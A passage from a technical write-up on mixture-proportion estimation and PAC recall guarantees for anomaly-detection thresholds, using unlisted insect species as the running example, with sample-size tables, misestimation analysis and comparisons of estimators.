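The first term comes from chance variation in the number of aliens above the score, and the second from nominals that score as high as aliens. If f is much smaller than α, the first term dominates and the required n grows only with 1/α. If f stays the same while aliens become rarer, the second term comes to dominate and n grows with 1/α².

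The next table applies the exact variance formula at the score where Fa is 0.05. It shows the n at which 1.645 standard errors equal 0.05. With that n, the normal approximation implies that F̂a is too low by more than 0.05 in about one pair of samples out of 20.

| α | n if f = 0 | n if f = 1% | n if f = 30% | n in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4,200 | 4,500 | 10,000 | 71,000 |
| 0.10 | 9,300 | 11,000 | 43,000 | 315,000 |
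| 0.05 | 20,000 | 27,000 | 178,000 | 1.3 million |
| 0.01 | 102,000 | 311,000 | 4.5 million | 35 million |

When α falls from 0.10 to 0.01, n rises 11-fold if there are no false positives and 104-fold if the false positive rate is 30%. A false positive rate of 1% (middle column) barely changes n when a fifth of the insects are aliens, but triples it when only one in a hundred is. A better detector therefore reduces both false alarms and the number of specimens the user has to collect.

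These figures are not guarantees, because they apply to one fixed score and the algorithm chooses its score from the data. But the guarantee does not require accuracy at every score. Recall falls below 1 − η only if the threshold lands above the η quantile of the alien scores. The algorithm takes the highest score that qualifies, so errors at scores below that quantile cannot move the threshold above it. Above the quantile, the false positive rate is never more than its value at the quantile. If f now stands for that value, the bound on the variance applies at every score from the quantile up.

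Massart's inequality does not use this, because it allows the same error everywhere, including the middle of the distribution, where an empirical CDF varies most. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) describes bands that can be much narrower at both ends of a distribution. With a good detector, the threshold is near the upper end of the nominal scores, where these bands help most.

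Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, prove the kind of bound that the argument needs. Let σ² = F(1 − F), and let Δ be at least a constant times (log log n)/n. They show that, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−cΔn) for some constant c, the gap between the empirical and true CDFs is at most σ√Δ at every score where σ² is at least Δ. A corollary covers the remaining scores by adding a term of order Δ. Using this for both samples, above the η quantile of the alien scores, gives a sufficient sample size of order

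(α + f)/(α²ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + log log n)

This turns the variance calculation into a guarantee. Apart from the last factor, the required number of samples is of order 1/α when f is at most about α, and of order 1/α² when f stays fixed. Bartl and Mendelson also prove that every bound of this form needs the log log term, but the term is only about 2.6 for a million items.

Their constants are unspecified, so the result gives a rate of growth but not the number of insects needed. Other work comes closer to a usable figure. *Tight Bounds for Local Glivenko-Cantelli* (2023) contains a version of the inequality for a chosen interval of scores that is tighter when the variance is small throughout the interval. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* also has a variance-dependent bound, with explicit constants. *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*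 (2026) gives explicit constants for a more general class of functions and for any sample size. To apply such a bound, a user would have to use the clean sample to put a limit on f, which she can do accurately.

### What no method can avoid

The variance calculation applies to only one algorithm, and a better one might need less data. Guaranteeing recall alone requires no data, because a system that raises an alarm for every insect misses nothing. Any lower limit on n must therefore take into account the false alarms a method raises while guaranteeing recall.

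Suppose two streams have the same small α, which the user knows. In both, nominal scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Alien scores are also normal with standard deviation 1, but their mean is 1 in the first stream and 2 in the second. The threshold for 95% recall is −0.64 in the first stream, which flags 74% of the nominals, and 0.36 in the second, which flags 36%. If the mixed sample is too small to show which stream it came from, a method that guarantees 95% recall in both must usually choose a threshold of −0.64 or lower. In the second stream, that threshold flags at least 74% of the nominals, although flagging 36% would have been enough.

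Research on *contamination detection*, the problem of testing whether a sample contains any items from a foreign distribution, shows how large n must be before the data begin to distinguish the streams. Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2015), in *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection*, study normally distributed data in which a fraction of the items has a shifted mean. They prove that if the shift has an upper limit, no test can reliably detect every such contamination unless the fraction is at least of order 1/√n, so n must be at least of order 1/α². In the example, if n is far below 1/α² as α shrinks, both mixed samples look like purely nominal ones, and therefore like each other. A larger clean sample would not help, because the result already assumes that the nominal distribution is known exactly. For scores that overlap in this way, 1/α² is thus the right order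 of sample size for any method that works from the scores and is meant to achieve a nearly optimal false positive rate.

The limit is lower when some aliens score where nominals almost never do. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal, 2024) calculates detection rates for the case where the alien and nominal distributions are both known. If the two overlap everywhere, the smallest detectable fraction of aliens is typically of order 1/√n. If a fixed share of the aliens falls in a region with no nominals, the smallest detectable fraction is of order 1/n, so a fixed number of aliens is enough however large the sample. These two cases correspond to the two terms in the variance bound.

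*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) covers the cases in between, reproducing an earlier result for normal scores in which the aliens' mean is higher by √(2r ln n). The critical fraction falls from about n^(−1/2) when r is near zero to n^(−3/4) when r is ¼ and about n^(−1) when r is 1. At r = ¼, the shift is about 2.1 standard deviations for 10,000 items, and the necessary n grows roughly as α^(−4/3). These rates are minimum requirements because detecting aliens is easier than estimating a quantile of their scores, so setting an accurate threshold may take more data.

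Earlier guarantees for learning from two samples depend on the alien fraction α in the same way. Blanchard and colleagues fix the false positive rate and minimise the misses. Their bound on the excess miss rate also divides the sampling errors by α, so the sample size they need grows as 1/α², ignoring logarithmic factors.

The dependence on ε is harder to improve. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, study classifiers trained on labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture. They prove that, even when the learner knows the proportions of the mixture, both sample sizes must be of order 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, for the classifier's error to come within ε of the lowest that its type of rule can achieve. Their proof concerns the total error rate rather than recall, and it uses a mixture with equal proportions, so it does not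 show how the requirement grows as one class becomes rare. Still, even a better algorithm probably could not avoid quadrupling the samples each time the user halves ε.

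## What happens when the alien fraction is over- or underestimated

All these sample sizes assume that the user knows α. In practice she gives the algorithm a value α′, which may be wrong. Apart from sampling error, the algorithm then computes

F′a(x) = (Fm(x) − (1 − α′)F0(x)) / α′

Substituting the mixture equation for Fm gives

F′a(x) = ((α′ − α)F0(x) + αFa(x)) / α′

Suppose a sample contains 900 nominals and 100 aliens, and the user enters α′ = 0.11. The subtraction removes only 890 nominals, so the other ten count as aliens. F′a is then the CDF of the 100 real aliens plus these ten, whose scores have the same distribution as the nominals'. With α′ = 0.09, the subtraction removes 910 nominals, ten more than the sample contains, and F′a is usually too low.

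### The guarantee for an upper bound

Both papers by Liu and colleagues include a corollary for users who know only an upper bound α′ on the alien fraction α. If the detector is admissible and n satisfies the formula in Theorem 1 with α′ in place of α, then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least a share 1 − η of future aliens.

By the same argument as in Theorem 1, the miss rate at the threshold τ for the real and phantom aliens together, F′a(τ), is at most η with probability at least 1 − δ.

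Admissibility is needed to get from there to the real aliens alone. The two functions differ by

F′a(x) − Fa(x) = ((α′ − α)/α′) × (F0(x) − Fa(x))

An admissible detector satisfies F0 ≥ Fm. Since F0 − Fm = α(F0 − Fa), this is the same as F0 ≥ Fa. Therefore Fa(τ) ≤ F′a(τ) ≤ η. The phantom aliens tend to score lower than the real ones, so a threshold low enough for phantom and real aliens together is low enough for the real aliens.

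The required n depends on α′ rather than α, so overestimating α reduces n. With ε and δ at 0.05 and a true α of 0.10, entering α′ = 0.20 lowers n from 315,000 to 71,000. But the overestimate also lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

### When aliens score lower than nominals

Suppose a detector ranks in exactly the wrong order, scoring every alien below every nominal, and let α = 0.10, α′ = 0.20 and q = 0.05. Half of the supposed aliens are then nominals. Since F0 is zero at all the alien scores, F′a = Fa/2 there. F′a reaches 0.05 where Fa is 0.10, so the threshold misses 10% of the aliens instead of 5%.

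The damage has a limit, which Liu and colleagues do not mention but which follows from the formula for F′a. Since α′F′a = (α′ − α)F0 + αFa, and the first term cannot be negative,

αFa ≤ α′F′a

Sampling error aside, the miss rate is therefore at most qα′/α for any detector, admissible or not. The reversed detector reaches this limit. With sampling error, the limit is ηα′/α. A user who is sure α lies between 0.05 and 0.10 could enter 0.10 and aim for half the miss rate she is willing to accept. She would then need no assumption about the detector, but she would have to collect larger samples or accept more false alarms.

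She can also tell from the false positive rate whether admissibility matters. F′a(τ) is a weighted average of F0(τ) and Fa(τ). If the average is at most η but the miss rate Fa(τ) is above η, then F0(τ) must be below η, so the threshold flags more than a fraction 1 − η of nominals. For a guaranteed recall of 95%, a lack of admissibility can therefore break the guarantee only if the threshold flags more than 95% of nominals, which the clean sample would reveal before deployment. At any threshold worth using, an upper bound on α is enough without assuming admissibility.

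### Detectors that get the order wrong

Liu and colleagues expect most reasonable detectors to be admissible, and argue that an inadmissible detector has effectively no signal to separate aliens from nominals. But a detector can also have a strong signal in the wrong direction, scoring aliens as more normal than nominals. The best-documented cases are generative image models. These models learn to assign a high *likelihood*, or probability density, to images like those they were trained on, so a low likelihood seems a natural sign of an alien.

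Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The house numbers got higher likelihoods, averaging 2.389 bits per dimension (lower means more likely) against 3.464 for CIFAR-10 photographs the model had not seen. The same thing happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and when they used two other kinds of generative model. It did not happen when they trained Glow on house numbers and tested it on CIFAR-10. Whether a detector is admissible therefore depends on the aliens as well as the detector.

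Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow on this pair of datasets. AUROC is the probability that a random alien gets a higher anomaly score than a random nominal, and it is at least 50% for an admissible detector. At 6.4%, any threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers also flags at least 93% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the detector would be useless even if the user knew α exactly. (Aliens above the threshold outscore every nominal below it, so 0.95 times the fraction of nominals below it, F0(τ), cannot exceed 0.064.)

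According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the reversal is most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a decomposition that shows why. For a model M, the average log-likelihood of nominals minus that of aliens is

KL(Da‖M) − KL(D0‖M) + H(Da) − H(D0)

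The KL terms measure how badly the model fits each distribution, and H is entropy, which is higher for more complex and varied data. If the aliens are simple enough, the result is negative even when the model fits the nominals perfectly and the second term is zero, so better training on nominals would not correct this. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists other explanations, including errors in the fitted model and low-level image features that different datasets share.

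Some remedies change the score. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) tests whether likelihoods are typical of nominal data, so unusually high values also count as suspicious. This detected the unfamiliar data in several of the cases that had failed. Kim and Yoon add noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that look less like the nominals, and this restored the expected order in ten pairs of datasets. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a recent type of image generator, can still fail badly at this task.

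The reversal seems to be rarer in tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested a likelihood-based detector on 47 tabular datasets, and it had the highest average AUROC, 86%, of the 14 methods compared. However, they count a reversal only if most other detectors do clearly better. This excludes the yeast dataset, where their detector and most of the others had an AUROC below 50%, a result which indicates that those detectors are inadmissible for yeast.

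A user can check for violations of admissibility because it compares F0 with Fm, and she has a sample from each. A score at which F̂m is clearly above F̂0 is evidence against admissibility. The check is weak when aliens are rare, because Fm exceeds F0 by only α(Fa − F0). With α at 0.10 and 10,000 items in each sample, F̂m would have to exceed F̂0 by about 0.03 to rule out chance by Massart's inequality, so Fa would have to exceed F0 by about 0.3. She could also score items with a classifier trained to distinguish the clean sample from the mixed one. If the classifier is accurate, it gives high scores to the kinds of items that are more common in the mixed sample, even if they look simple.

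### The cost of an overestimate

Liu and colleagues warn that an overestimate causes more false alarms, and they measure how many, but they do not derive a formula. For a detector that separates aliens from nominals perfectly, one follows from F′a. At the nominal scores Fa is zero, so

F′a(x) = ((α′ − α)/α′) × F0(x)

This rises to (α′ − α)/α′ at the highest nominal score. If that value is at most q, or equivalently if α′ − α ≤ qα′, the threshold stays above the nominals and there are no false alarms. Otherwise the threshold is where F0 = qα′/(α′ − α), and the false positive rate is

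1 − qα′/(α′ − α)

In the example with α′ = 0.11, the algorithm sets the threshold to catch 95% of 110 supposed aliens, or 104.5. Only 100 are real, so the threshold has to drop until it also catches 4.5 of the 10 phantoms, or 45%. Phantoms score like nominals, so the algorithm then flags 45% of the nominals as well.

As long as there are no false alarms, the threshold flags a fraction (1 − q)α′ of the mixture, all of it aliens, so recall is (1 − q)α′/α. The table gives the results for a perfect detector with α = 0.10, q = 0.05 and unlimited data.

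| α′ | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 76% | 0% |
| 0.09 | 85.5% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.105 | 99.8% | 0% |
| 0.11 | 100% | 45% |
| 0.12 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 90% |

False alarms begin when α′ exceeds α/(1 − q), which is about 5% above the true value when q is 0.05. α′ can therefore be too high by 0.021 if α is 0.40, but only by 0.005 if α is 0.10 and 0.0005 if α is 0.01. An absolute error that is harmless when aliens are common can cause many false alarms when they are rare.

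In the extreme case, the stream contains no aliens, so Fm equals F0, and F′a also equals F0 whatever the value of α′. The threshold is then the 0.05 quantile of the nominal scores, and 95% of the nominals raise alarms. This happens with every detector because none of the supposed aliens exist.

The Shuttle benchmark comes closest to perfect separation. The next table compares the formulas with the averages that Liu and colleagues measured on it in 2022, with q at 0.05.

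| α | α′ | Recall, formula | Recall, measured | False positive rate, formula | False positive rate, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 95.0% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.104 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 0% | 3.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.108 | 100% | 99.8% | 32.5% | 17.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.208 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.408 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 0% | 0.1% |

The formulas predict recall closely, but the false positive rate only roughly. With α′ at 0.104, the exact F′a reaches 0.038 at the top of the nominal scores, just under q. In some runs, a small upward error pushes the estimate above q, and the threshold then drops far into the nominal scores. With α′ at 0.108, the exact F′a reaches 0.074. Sampling error typically moves the estimate by about 0.07 in the middle of the nominal scores, so in many runs the estimate falls below q at a higher score than the exact curve does. The algorithm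 uses the highest such score as its threshold, so it raises fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. Averaged over runs, the false positive rate therefore rises gradually, while the formula gives a sudden jump.

A lower target recall gives more room for error. With α = 0.10 and α′ = 0.108, the false positive rate on Shuttle was 0.8% for a target of 90%, 17.4% for 95% and 33.9% for 98%.

### Overestimates with weaker detectors

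For a detector that separates less well, let R = 1 − q be the target recall and f the false positive rate at the threshold. Setting F′a equal to q and solving for Fa gives

recall = R + ((α′ − α)/α) × (R − f)

This holds for any detector, apart from sampling error. Recall rises most when the detector has few false positives. For a detector no better than chance, f equals R and the value of α′ makes no difference. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with α = 0.40 and α′ = 0.408, the measured false positive rate was 34.8%. The formula gives a recall of 96.2%, which matches the measured recall.

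The next table shows how many percentage points recall and the false positive rate (FPR) rose when Liu and colleagues set α′ to α + 0.008 instead of α, with a target recall of 95%.

| Dataset | FPR at α′ = α = 0.10 | Rise in recall, α = 0.10 | Rise in FPR, α = 0.10 | Rise in recall, α = 0.40 | Rise in FPR, α = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.2% | 4.6 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Page blocks | 18.8% | 3.4 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
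| Optical digits | 23.1% | 3.4 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Letter recognition | 23.6% | 3.0 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| MNIST | 34.0% | 3.0 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Landsat | 34.8% | 2.4 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.8% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Covertype | 79.0% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

When a tenth of the items were aliens, the dataset with the best separation had the largest increase in false alarms. False alarms hardly changed on Covertype, because the detector was already flagging most of its nominal items.

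Liu and colleagues also overestimated α by 0.002 to 0.010 on the six UCI datasets in the table (all but MNIST and Tiny ImageNet). Across true α values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, recall rose by 0.001 to 0.047 and the false positive rate by 0 to 0.246. They conclude that an accurate α is very important for controlling false alarms.

The 2018 experiments gave larger increases, up to 0.05 in recall and 0.336 in the false positive rate, but some of these results are hard to reconcile with the stated values of α′. Since f cannot be negative, the formula limits recall to (1 − q)α′/α, which is 96.9% for α = 0.40 and α′ = 0.408. Liu and colleagues reported recall of 99.7% for Shuttle in that setting, with a false positive rate that rose from 6.0% to 21.8%. Sampling error is too small to explain recall that far above the limit. The effective overestimate in those runs was probably larger than the stated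 one, so the 2022 figures are a better guide.

### The cost of an underestimate

The experiments with a deliberately wrong α′ cover only overestimates, but for a perfect detector, recall is still (1 − q)α′/α when α′ is too low. With α = 0.10 and α′ = 0.08, this is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76% instead of 95%. In the sample of 1,000 insects, the algorithm sets the threshold to catch 76 aliens, which is 95% of the estimated 80, but the sample contains 100.

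Admissibility doesn't help when α′ is below α. The factor (α′ − α)/α′ in the proof of the corollary is then negative, so F′a is at most Fa for an admissible detector, and the threshold appears to miss fewer aliens than it does.

Underestimating the alien fraction reduces recall most when the detector is perfect. If the target is 95% recall (q = 5%) and the estimate α′ is 20% below the true fraction α, a perfect detector's recall falls to 76%. With a detector whose threshold flags 30% of the nominals, it falls to 82%. Sampling error aside, recall for any detector is at least (1 − q)α′/α, so a user who knows that her α′ is at most 20% too low can count on 76%. Choosing a smaller q does not always restore 95% recall, because with a perfect detector even q = 0 gives only 80%.

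An underestimate is also harder to notice than an overestimate. If the user of a perfect detector enters 0.12 instead of 0.10, she can see from the clean sample before deployment that the threshold flags 70% of the nominals. If she enters 0.08, the threshold flags none of them, just as it would with the correct value. The only sign of the error is that F′a falls to −0.25 at the top of the nominal scores, and a real CDF cannot be negative. Some methods of estimating α check for negative values, but sampling error can produce or hide them in small samples.

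A slightly high α′ is therefore safer for a user who cares mostly about recall. A small overestimate can also make up for some of the recall lost to sampling error. On the letter recognition data, which had only about 800 items in each sample, recall was 89.8% with the correct α of 0.10 and 92.8% with α′ = 0.108.

If the false positive rate is high, however, she cannot simply lower α′ until the rate looks acceptable. The ten phantom aliens in the example produce the same F′a as ten real aliens that score like nominals. If those ten are real, 95% recall requires flagging 45% of the nominals, and a lower α′ would reduce false alarms only by missing real aliens.

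## Where a bound on the alien fraction can come from

A user cannot work out α from the clean and mixed samples alone, however large they are. Suppose again that the mixed sample contains 900 nominals and 100 aliens. Its scores would look the same if it contained 800 nominals and 200 aliens, and the extra 100 aliens scored exactly as nominals do.

### The smallest fraction that fits

The same argument works for any α′ above α, because F′a is still a valid CDF when some non-aliens are counted as aliens. In the extreme case, α′ is 1, F′a equals Fm, and every insect in the mixed sample counts as an alien.

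Going down from α, there is a limit. If the user attributes too much of the mixture to nominals, some range of scores ends up with a negative number of aliens. Liu and colleagues follow Patra and Sen in writing α0 for the smallest fraction γ at which (Fm − (1 − γ)F0)/γ is still a CDF. If the scores have probability densities f0, fa and fm, this is

α0 = 1 − min(fm/f0) = α × (1 − min(fa/f0))

where min stands for the lowest value over all scores. The smallest fraction equals the true one only if fa/f0 falls to zero somewhere, so that some scores are common among nominals and practically absent among aliens. The usual name for this condition is *irreducibility*. Blanchard and colleagues proved that whenever the mixture differs from the nominal distribution, there is exactly one way to split it into nominals and an irreducible alien distribution, and the alien share in that split is α0.

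Irreducibility can hold even when aliens and nominals overlap everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, where the nominal scores vary at least as much as the alien ones. But aliens may well vary more than nominals, since they can come from many species. If nominal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and alien scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the ratio fa/f0 never drops below 0.26, so irreducibility fails. With α at 0.10, α0 is then 0.074.

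The user cannot test for irreducibility either. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) point out in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* that a clean distribution and a mixture determine at most the largest share of the mixture that could be nominal. The user can only assume that the remainder contains all the aliens, because nobody has identified them.

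α0 also depends on the detector. A score condenses many measurements into one number, so aliens that differ from nominals in the original measurements may get the same scores as nominals. α0 computed from scores can therefore be lower than α0 computed from the full measurements, but never higher.

### Aliens that score like nominals

Suppose 30 of the 100 aliens in the sample have the same score distribution as the nominals, so α0 is 0.07. A user who enters α′ = 0.07 gets a plausible F′a with no negative values, but it describes only the other 70 aliens. With q at 0.05, the threshold catches 66 or 67 of those. If the false positive rate is 3%, it also catches about one of the 30 that score like nominals. Recall is then 67%, while the user believes it is 95%.

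Even with the true α, she could reach 95% recall only by flagging 83% of the nominals, because the threshold would have to be low enough to catch all 70 distinctive aliens and 25 of the other 30. She would at least see that false positive rate in the clean sample and could look for a better detector. If she uses 0.07, she can't detect the problem from either sample.

### A lower bound exists, but no upper bound

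Theorem 7 of Blanchard and colleagues also gives a lower bound on the alien fraction that holds with a stated confidence and no assumptions about the distributions. In the earlier worked example, there is a score at which F0 is 0.97 and Fm is 0.88. Nominals scoring at or below it make up (1 − α) × 0.97 of the mixture, which cannot exceed 0.88. So α must be at least 1 − 0.88/0.97, or about 0.093.

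With finite samples the user has to allow for error in both numbers. If t is the largest likely error in each empirical CDF, the bound becomes

1 − (F̂m + t)/(F̂0 − t)

Massart's inequality gives a suitable t for every score at once, so she can use the score that yields the highest bound. At 95% confidence, the score in the example gives no useful lower bound with 1,000 items in each sample, 0.063 with 10,000, and 0.084 with 100,000. The theorem also covers classifiers more general than thresholds on a score, and Blanchard and colleagues show that the bound converges to α0 as the samples grow and the classifiers become more flexible.

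The recall guarantee needs an upper bound on α, but their Theorem 9 shows that an upper confidence bound valid for all distributions must be trivial, meaning it can only report that α is at most 1. The proof compares two streams. In the first, a tenth of the insects are aliens, and a narrow band of scores contains one nominal in a million and no aliens. In the second, every insect is an alien, and the scores are distributed as in the first stream's mixture except that none fall in the band. A mixed sample of 10,000 from the first stream has a 99% chance of containing nothing from the band, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample from the second. A method that often reported an upper bound below 1 for the first stream would therefore do so almost as often for the second, where α is 1. Narrowing the band can make the remaining difference arbitrarily small.

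The aliens in the second stream are irreducible because the band contains nominals but no aliens. The theorem therefore applies even if the user assumes that α equals α0. It requires only nominal events of arbitrarily small probability, which any continuous measurement has. Blanchard and colleagues note an exception for data with finitely many possible values. A user could create such data by sorting the scores into 20 bins, but the upper bound would then be on the α0 of the binned scores, and that α0 may be lower than α.

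As a corollary, for any fixed sample sizes and any estimator, some pair of distributions makes the average error at least 1/6. An estimator can still be accurate in a given application, but its rate of convergence can't be guaranteed without assuming something about the aliens. Liu and colleagues accept this and say they know of no method that gives a useful upper bound on α from the two samples.

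### Bounds from expert knowledge

The upper bound must then come from outside the two samples. For example, an ecologist might have a survey of the same stream from previous years in which every specimen was identified. If 6% to 9% of those specimens belonged to unlisted species, the ecologist could enter 0.12 as the bound to be safe. This works as long as the aliens have not become much more common since.

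Experts may find it easier to describe aliens than to count them, and such a description can be enough. Let A be a group of insects that is common among the listed species and rare among unlisted ones, for instance those with a particular wing pattern. Write P0(A), Pa(A) and Pm(A) for the shares of nominals, aliens and mixed items in A. The mixture equation gives

α = (P0(A) − Pm(A)) / (P0(A) − Pa(A))

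If an expert is confident that Pa(A) is at most b, and b is less than P0(A), replacing Pa(A) with b gives an upper bound on α. Suppose that half of the clean sample has the pattern, 45.2% of the mixed sample has it, and the expert says that at most 5% of aliens do. Then α is at most 0.048/0.45, or 0.107. With 10,000 items in each sample, allowing for sampling error raises the bound to about 0.13.

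The weak point is b, because the expert is making a claim about species that may be new to her. Theorem 9 implies that every upper bound on α involves such a claim. The lower bound from Theorem 7 can at least help detect an upper bound that is too low. If an expert puts α below 0.05 and the samples give a lower bound of 0.063, she is very probably wrong.

### Nine ways to estimate α

Many users will have no bound. For them, Liu and colleagues tested nine estimators of α0, which are based on four ideas.

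Four of the estimators come from work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in 2016. They represent each distribution as a point in a high-dimensional space, so nominals can be removed from the mixture by subtracting points. They subtract the largest nominal share that leaves a remainder close to the representation of a probability distribution. The KM1 version limits how far the remainder can be from such a representation, and KM2 limits how fast that distance changes. Liu and colleagues applied both versions to the original measurements and to the anomaly scores.

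Two other methods, C-ROC and ROC, train a classifier to distinguish clean items from mixed ones. C-ROC uses a random forest, and ROC uses kernel logistic regression. For each threshold on the classifier's output, both methods divide the share of mixed items left unflagged by the share of clean items left unflagged. They then subtract the smallest ratio from 1. The lower bound of Blanchard and colleagues uses the same calculation but adds an allowance for sampling error.

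The SPY method hides some clean items among the mixed ones as "spies" and trains a random forest to separate clean from mixed. It treats mixed items that look less nominal than the spies as reliable aliens. It then trains a second forest to separate these from the clean items, and estimates the alien fraction as the share of the mixed sample that this forest labels as alien.

The last two methods build on Patra and Sen, who looked at how far the raw F̂a is from the nearest CDF. As the samples grow, this distance shrinks towards zero if γ is at least α0 and stays large otherwise. In a finite sample the distance is never exactly zero, so the user has to decide what counts as small. C-PS applies the idea to the output of a random forest.

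In their own method, Liu and colleagues estimate γ by simulation. They try γ = 0.005, 0.010 and so on. For each value, they repair F̂a to the nearest CDF, then build many artificial mixed samples, drawing a share γ of the items from the repaired alien distribution and the rest from the clean sample. The estimate is the first γ at which the distance in the real data lies between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the distances in the artificial samples. They call this choice of quantiles entirely heuristic.

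The first test used artificial data with up to 1,000 items per sample, where α0 was close to α. The four kernel estimators and the bootstrap method tended to overestimate α. KM1 and KM2, when applied to the original measurements, overestimated it severely if aliens were few and samples small. C-ROC and ROC tended to underestimate α. All the estimates except SPY's moved towards the true value as the samples grew.

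Liu and colleagues then used five of the estimators to set thresholds on six UCI datasets, leaving out the kernel methods because they were slow. The samples ranged from about 800 items for letter recognition to 10,000 for Covertype, and α was 0.10, 0.20 or 0.40. SPY consistently overestimated α and caused many false alarms. The other four performed about equally well. With larger samples, their estimates came closer to the true α, recall came closer to the 95% target, and the false positive rate came closer to the rate that the true α would have given.

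The exception was Covertype, where the bootstrap method seriously underestimated α from Isolation Forest scores, while the other estimators, which used classifier outputs, still did well. This is probably because α0 depends on the score. The Isolation Forest hardly separates aliens from nominals on Covertype, so a small alien fraction can explain the difference between the two score distributions.

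Liu and colleagues recommend computing the bootstrap, C-PS and C-ROC estimates, then using the bootstrap value if the three are similar and C-ROC otherwise. Falling back on C-ROC is risky for a user who cares mostly about recall, because it tended to underestimate α in the artificial data, and underestimating α lowers recall. Such a user might prefer the largest of the three estimates.

None of these estimates carries a PAC guarantee. The corollary for a known upper bound applies only if α′ is at least α, and no estimator comes with a known probability of meeting that condition. Good average results on six datasets are evidence that the approach often works, but they do not bound the miss rate on another dataset.

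### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods replace irreducibility with other assumptions. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, assume that two measurements are statistically independent among the aliens, and search for the alien fraction at which the subtraction leaves the measurements independent. They tested this with 2,000 items in each sample and aliens making up 30% to 80% of the mixture, after relabelling a fifth of the nominals as aliens to break irreducibility. Average errors on four datasets ranged from 0.013 to 0.053, compared with 0.027 to 0.077 for the best of three older methods on each dataset. However, they had resampled the data to make the independence assumption true. In a stream with several unlisted species, it would often be false, because insects of the larger species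 have both longer legs and longer wings. Its advantage over irreducibility is that users can test it on unlabelled data. Kanamori and colleagues extend the approach to several mixtures with different proportions and no clean sample. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, had earlier proposed a more general condition, but Hirose and colleagues object that it requires the highest probability of being nominal that any kind of item reaches, which users seldom have. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) proves that its estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true fraction in large samples if its model of the two densities is correct. Such results support approximate confidence intervals, but they do not supply the finite-sample upper bound that the recall guarantee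 requires.

### Labelling part of the mixed sample

A user can avoid assumptions about the aliens by having an expert label a random subset of the mixed sample. The number of aliens among m labelled items then follows a binomial distribution, which gives a valid upper confidence bound on α. When α is 0.10, the 95% upper bound is about 1.645 × √(0.09/m) above the estimate. With 1,000 labels, this margin is 0.016. Using α′ = 0.116 with a perfect detector and q = 0.05 would then flag about 63% of the nominals. Reducing the margin to 0.005, where false alarms begin, takes about 9,700 labels. δ also has to include the probability that this bound fails.

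Those 9,700 labels would include about 970 aliens. She would then not need the subtraction, because she could set the threshold from those aliens' scores.

The user needs far fewer than 970 labelled aliens. Suppose the user has m randomly chosen aliens and sets the threshold just below their lowest score. The true miss rate exceeds η only if all m aliens scored above the η quantile of Fa. Each does with probability 1 − η, so the probability of failure is (1 − η)^m. With η at 0.05, this is 0.051 for 58 aliens and 0.048 for 59, so 59 labelled aliens are enough to certify 95% recall with 95% confidence. Statisticians call such a threshold a *tolerance limit*, and Samuel Wilks developed this kind of argument in the 1940s.

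At α = 0.10, the expert has to label about 590 insects on average to find 59 aliens, and about 720 to be 95% sure of finding them. For the same recall and confidence, Theorem 1 requires about 1.26 million items in each sample if q is 0.025. The number of labels grows only as 1/α, to 5,900 when one insect in a hundred is an alien. The certificate does not depend on α or admissibility, and the user needs clean items only to train the detector and measure false alarms.

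The drawback of this method is its low threshold. On average, a threshold at the lowest of 59 alien scores misses only 1 in 60 future aliens, so recall is typically above 98% and there are more false alarms than 95% recall would require. With more labelled aliens, the user can raise the threshold above the k lowest of their m scores, provided that P(Binomial(m, η) ≤ k) ≤ δ. The next table gives the typical false positive rate for the normally distributed scores from the earlier example on choosing q, where the alien mean is 3 standard deviations above the nominal mean.

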